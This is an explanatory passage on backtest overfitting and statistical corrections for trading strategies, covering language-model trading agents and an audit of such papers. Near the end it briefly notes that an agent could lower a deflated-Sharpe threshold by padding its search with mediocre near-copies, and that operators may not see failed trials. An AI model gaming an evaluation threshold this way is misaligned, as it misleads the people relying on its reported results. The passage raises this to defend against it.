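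Readers of a backtest are in the same position if they don't know how many versions the researcher tried. Someone who tests a language-model trader with five prompts, four lookback windows, three markets and two start dates has run 120 backtests, though it may feel like work on a single strategy. Xu and colleagues point out that memory settings, agent roles, the choice of model and the stopping rule can also be varied. Their example is FinMem, a trading agent with a layered memory, whose developers chose its attitude to risk by the highest total return in the test period. The developers also repeated their runs five times and ran a significance test, but neither step corrects for having picked the best setting. Xu and colleagues found no correction for the number of configurations in any of the evaluations they coded.

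Fitting a strategy's parameters is a search too, over infinitely many versions. Paulsen and Söhl (2017), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, derived an estimate of what remains on new data. If a researcher tunes $k$ parameters on $T$ years of data and gets a Sharpe ratio of $\hat\rho$, the estimated future ratio is

$$\hat\rho - \frac{k}{T\hat\rho}.$$

For five parameters and a ratio of 1, the formula gives 0.5 with ten years of data and zero with five. It assumes that returns depend linearly on the parameters, and it covers only the parameters that the researcher tuned formally.

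Searches by other people also matter, even when a new paper tests only one rule. Researchers and traders have studied the same US share prices for decades, so the rule may be famous only because it happened to work on those prices. Sullivan, Timmermann and White addressed this problem for rules based on past prices in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*. They expanded a set of 26 rules from an earlier study to represent the full range of rules from which it was drawn, and evaluated the larger set on 100 years of daily data for the Dow Jones Industrial Average.

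### White's Reality Check

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value of the best strategy by the number of strategies tried. It is too strict when the strategies resemble each other. White's Reality Check uses the data to work out how good the best of these particular strategies would look by luck. Its input is the daily performance of every strategy tried, relative to a benchmark such as buying and holding. With $f_{k,t}$ for the advantage of strategy $k$ on day $t$, and $\bar f_k$ for its average over $n$ days, it works as follows:

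1. Calculate the best result, $V = \max_k \sqrt n\,\bar f_k$.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one, using the same days for all strategies.
3. Calculate each strategy's average $\bar f_k^*$ in this history and record $V^* = \max_k \sqrt n\,(\bar f_k^* - \bar f_k)$. Subtracting $\bar f_k$ removes whatever advantage the strategy had, so $V^*$ reflects luck alone.
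4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which $V^*$ exceeds $V$.

White applied the Reality Check to daily forecasts of the S&P 500. Each of 3,654 linear models used three of 29 indicators calculated from past prices, and the benchmark forecast a constant return. Over 758 trading days up to May 1994, the best model had an out-of-sample R² of about 1.2%. By the Campbell-Thompson formula, that would imply an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 if it were real. Tested as if it were the only model, the best model had a p-value of 0.107. The Reality Check gave 0.367, so luck would produce a best model at least this good in more than a third of such searches.

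Researchers can also use the method to continue each other's searches without revealing their models. Apart from the data and the benchmark, the next researcher needs only the current $V$, the list of $V^*$ values and the settings that reproduce the random draws. But the p-value is too low if anyone left out failed strategies.

### Hansen's test for superior predictive ability

The Reality Check can also be too strict. Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, showed that adding poor and irrelevant models makes the test less able to detect a strategy that beats the benchmark, and advised against using it in its original form. The test loses power because its statistic does not adjust for how volatile each strategy is, and because step 3 treats every strategy as exactly as good as the benchmark, including those that did clearly worse.

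The test for superior predictive ability, which Hansen published in its final form in 2005, takes the same input but makes two changes. First, it divides each $\sqrt n\,\bar f_k$ by its estimated standard deviation to get a t-statistic. Second, step 3 no longer subtracts a strategy's average if its t-statistic is below $-\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, which is about −2 for a few years of daily data. The strategy's losses then remain in the artificial histories, so it almost never comes out best in them.

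Suppose a low-risk strategy beats the benchmark by an average of 0.02% a day over 1,000 days, with a standard deviation of 0.2%, which gives a t-statistic of 3.2. The researcher also tried 100 independent strategies that were ten times as volatile and did clearly worse than the benchmark, with t-statistics of −3. The Reality Check gives a p-value close to 1 because it treats every strategy as if it truly matched the benchmark. If that were so, at least one of the 100 volatile strategies would nearly always beat the low-risk strategy's 0.02% by luck. Dividing each strategy's average gain or loss by its standard deviation lowers the p-value to about 8%. If the test also stops treating the losing strategies as if they matched the benchmark, the p-value falls to about 0.1%.

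Hansen's test also requires a complete list of trials. A low p-value means that at least one strategy probably beat the benchmark in the data tested, but it does not estimate how much that strategy will earn.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Both of these tests need the returns of every strategy. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction for selection and non-normal returns that needs only the best strategy's returns, the number of trials $N$, and the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios.

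1. Put $N$ and the standard deviation of the trials' ratios into the formula for the expected best of $N$ worthless strategies. The result is the threshold $S_0$.
2. Compare the best strategy's ratio $S$ with the threshold, using ratios per period for a record of $T$ periods:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\left(\frac{(S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3 S + \frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}S^2}}\right).$$

Here $\gamma_3$ and $\gamma_4$ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns, as in the formula for the minimum track record, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Researchers usually require a value of at least 0.95.

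If the best of 100 strategies tested over five years has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, its deflated Sharpe ratio is only about 0.79. The deflated ratio would be above 0.999 if that strategy were the only one tested. The best of 100 needs an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 to reach a deflated ratio of 0.95.

This hurdle of 1.87 is higher than necessary. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies exceeds it only about one time in 700, and exceeds 1.47 only one time in twenty. The higher hurdle also rejects more genuine strategies. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 would clear 1.87 about 3% of the time and 1.47 about 15% of the time. If the researcher had tested it alone, it would have passed 72% of the time. Stating a hypothesis in advance and testing nothing else therefore helps far more than any refinement of the correction.

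A researcher who runs 1,000 trials but reports only 10 gets a threshold that is far too low, and readers can't detect the error from the calculation.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) did much to popularize the term "backtest overfitting". The same team proposed a way to estimate how often the best strategy found in a search performs poorly on other data. The input is a table with a row for each day and a column for each strategy tried.

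1. Cut the days into 16 blocks of equal length.
2. Choose eight blocks for selecting a strategy and keep the other eight for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each way, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection blocks and its rank among all strategies in the test blocks.
4. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which the winner ranks in the bottom half.

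Independent worthless strategies give an average value of about 50%. A value near zero means the strategies that do best on one half of the data also tend to do well on the other, and a value of 80% means they tend to do poorly there.

The measure depends only on the strategies' ranks. If 99 strategies lose heavily and one loses a little, that one ranks first in nearly every split and the estimated probability is close to zero, even though the strategy is not worth trading. The estimate is also coarse when the table has only a few strategies.

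### A locked final holdout

A researcher who sets aside the latest years of data before the search begins does not need to count trials. The researcher can search the older data in any way, then choose one strategy, test it once on the later years and report the result, whether good or bad. The earlier trials could not have fit chance patterns in the later years, because the search did not use that data.

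Holding out data for a final test means that test uses a shorter record. A two-year holdout gives a standard error of about 0.7 on the annual Sharpe ratio, so it can confirm only a very strong strategy.

The protection also disappears with repeated use. Someone who tests 20 worthless strategies on the same two-year holdout can expect the best to show a ratio of about 1.3. The Ladder, one method computer scientists have developed for holdouts that many people query, reports a new score to a contestant only if it beats the previous best by a fixed step, so contestants learn little about the holdout from each attempt.

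Held-out historical data is never completely unseen, because the researcher already knows which shares did well in those years, and a language model may have been trained on that information too.

### When trials resemble each other

All the worked cases assume independent strategies, but a search usually produces many variations on a few ideas. If every pair among the 100 measured ratios has a correlation of 0.5, the expected best falls from about 1.1 to 0.8. The deflated Sharpe ratio allows for this without any adjustment, because similar strategies have similar ratios and the smaller spread lowers the threshold.

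The formula sets the threshold too high when the trials form clusters of similar strategies. If the 100 strategies are near-identical versions of seven ideas, the expected best is only about 0.6, but the formula with $N = 100$ still gives a threshold of about 1. The Reality Check and Hansen's test avoid this problem because they resample the same days for every strategy, which preserves the correlations between them.

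### What happens to published strategies

Academic research as a whole is also a search, in which journals publish the strategies that worked. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of US stock returns. Compared with their returns in the original study's data, portfolios based on these predictors earned on average 26% less between the end of that data and the study's publication, and 58% less after publication.

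The period between the end of a study's data and its publication makes it possible to separate the effect of chance from that of competition. A profit found by luck fades as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the paper, but traders can compete a profit away only after they learn of it. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% fall in returns during this period as an upper limit for the effect of chance findings, because some traders may see a draft before publication. They attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points after publication to traders who learned from the papers.

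Two other findings fit that explanation. Returns fell more after publication for predictors that had higher returns in the original study, which attract more traders. Lucky findings would also show this pattern. Returns remained higher for portfolios concentrated in illiquid and volatile shares, which are expensive to trade. Guo and Wachter likewise blamed competition for the decline of their market-timing portfolios.

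The average predictor kept some of its profit, so most of the published patterns were probably not pure chance. But the strategies later earned, before costs, less than half the return that an investor relying on the original figures would have expected.

### AI agents and a ledger of trials

An AI agent can produce and test strategies far faster than a person, and its operator may never see the failures. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) let language-model agents combine only features from a fixed list and ran every backtest through one piece of software that logged it. The number of trials used in the deflated Sharpe ratio came from this log.

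GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for large US stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021, and 99 of them were valid. The best one traded on recent price swings and trading volume, and its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks equally. Adjusting for the 102 trials on record gave a threshold of 1.21 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the 0.95 cutoff. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it gained 4.7%, while holding all the stocks equally gained 40.8%.

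The estimated probability of backtest overfitting had been only 1%, because the strategy kept its rank among candidates that mostly lost money. In another experiment, on 39 exchange-traded funds, the estimate was 80% and the agent's best strategy later lost 21%. Two of the passive investments in that experiment, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and an equal holding of all 39 funds, had positive Sharpe ratios over nine later years with 95% intervals that excluded zero, but no active strategy in the study did.

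Some of the rejected strategies may have been good. In five smaller searches, GPT-4.1 arrived at the same type of strategy each time, and all five versions made 26% to 33% in the later period, but none had a deflated value above 0.29. Gençay interprets this as insufficient evidence, not as proof that the strategies were worthless. A profit in the later period proves little by itself, though, because a strategy with random positions gained 23% over the nine years.

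Gençay also deliberately included a strategy that was given the next day's return in advance. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the later one, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. Neither the correction nor the later test period revealed the leak, so Gençay kept such features off the agents' list.

Gençay's follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), put the threshold inside the search. After each trial, the software recalculated the expected best ratio for the trials so far, and a strategy counted as a discovery only if its ratio was higher. This rule is looser than requiring a deflated value of 0.95, and the strategy with a ratio of 1.69 would have passed it. Even so, 36 of the 37 searches that used it ended without a discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. On later data, none of the selected strategies' ratios differed significantly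 from zero, but the typical margin of error was 0.9, so moderate skill would have gone unnoticed.

Many of the trials were near-duplicates. By one measure, 100 of them were equivalent to six to eight independent strategies, and by another, 10 to 32. Gençay warns that an agent can lower the threshold by adding mediocre near-copies, which shrink the spread of the ratios, and suggests never lowering the threshold during a search.

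The 100-trial searches cost about $1.80 each with GPT-4.1 and $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5. At those prices, 10,000 trials would cost $180 to $680 and raise the threshold by only about half. Stronger models might find better strategies, but the size of a search is not evidence that they did.

### An audit of 91 papers on language-model trading

Zhang audited how often researchers take such precautions, starting from a curated collection of 233 papers on language-model trading and related topics. The audit covered every paper with available full text in the relevant parts of the collection that dealt with trading agents or automated strategy discovery, or that gave a headline Sharpe ratio or annual return. Zhang fixed the resulting list of 91 papers, the coding rules and five predictions before coding began. Language models coded the papers and had to support each entry with a quotation, which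 a script checked against the text.

Of the 91 papers, 75 contained a trading test:

| Feature of the test | Papers | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts trading costs at a flat rate | 30 | 40% |
| Models trading costs from data | 7 | 9% |
| Controls for leakage from the model's training | 21 | 28% |
| Reports a number of trials | 23 | 31% |
| Corrects the result for the number of trials | 7 | 9% |
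| Compares with buying and holding or an index | 47 | 63% |
| Deducts costs, controls leakage and reports a trial count | 5 | 7% |

The median test covered 12 months. Zhang wrongly predicted that fewer than 10% of papers would report how many strategies they tried. But 13 of the 23 reported counts were of repeated runs of one configuration with different random seeds, which measure how much a result varies between runs. Only ten papers counted the candidate strategies they had searched.

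The shares describe one curated collection, which Zhang did not assemble through a systematic search. A second coder, who had not seen the first results, recoded 18 papers and agreed on 89% to 100% of entries, depending on the feature. Zhang sells research tools in this field, but has published the codes and quotations so that others can check them.

Zhang proposes that every paper on trading with language models report at least six things:

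1. the dates of the test and the number of assets;
2. the main model, its training cutoff, and whether the test came later;
3. the assumed costs and the break-even cost;
4. the number of strategies, prompts and configurations tried;
5. a statistic corrected for that number, such as the deflated Sharpe ratio;
6. a comparison with a benchmark or with random trades of the same kind.

The number of strategies tried is the hardest of these to reconstruct later, because a failed backtest leaves no record unless the software logs it.
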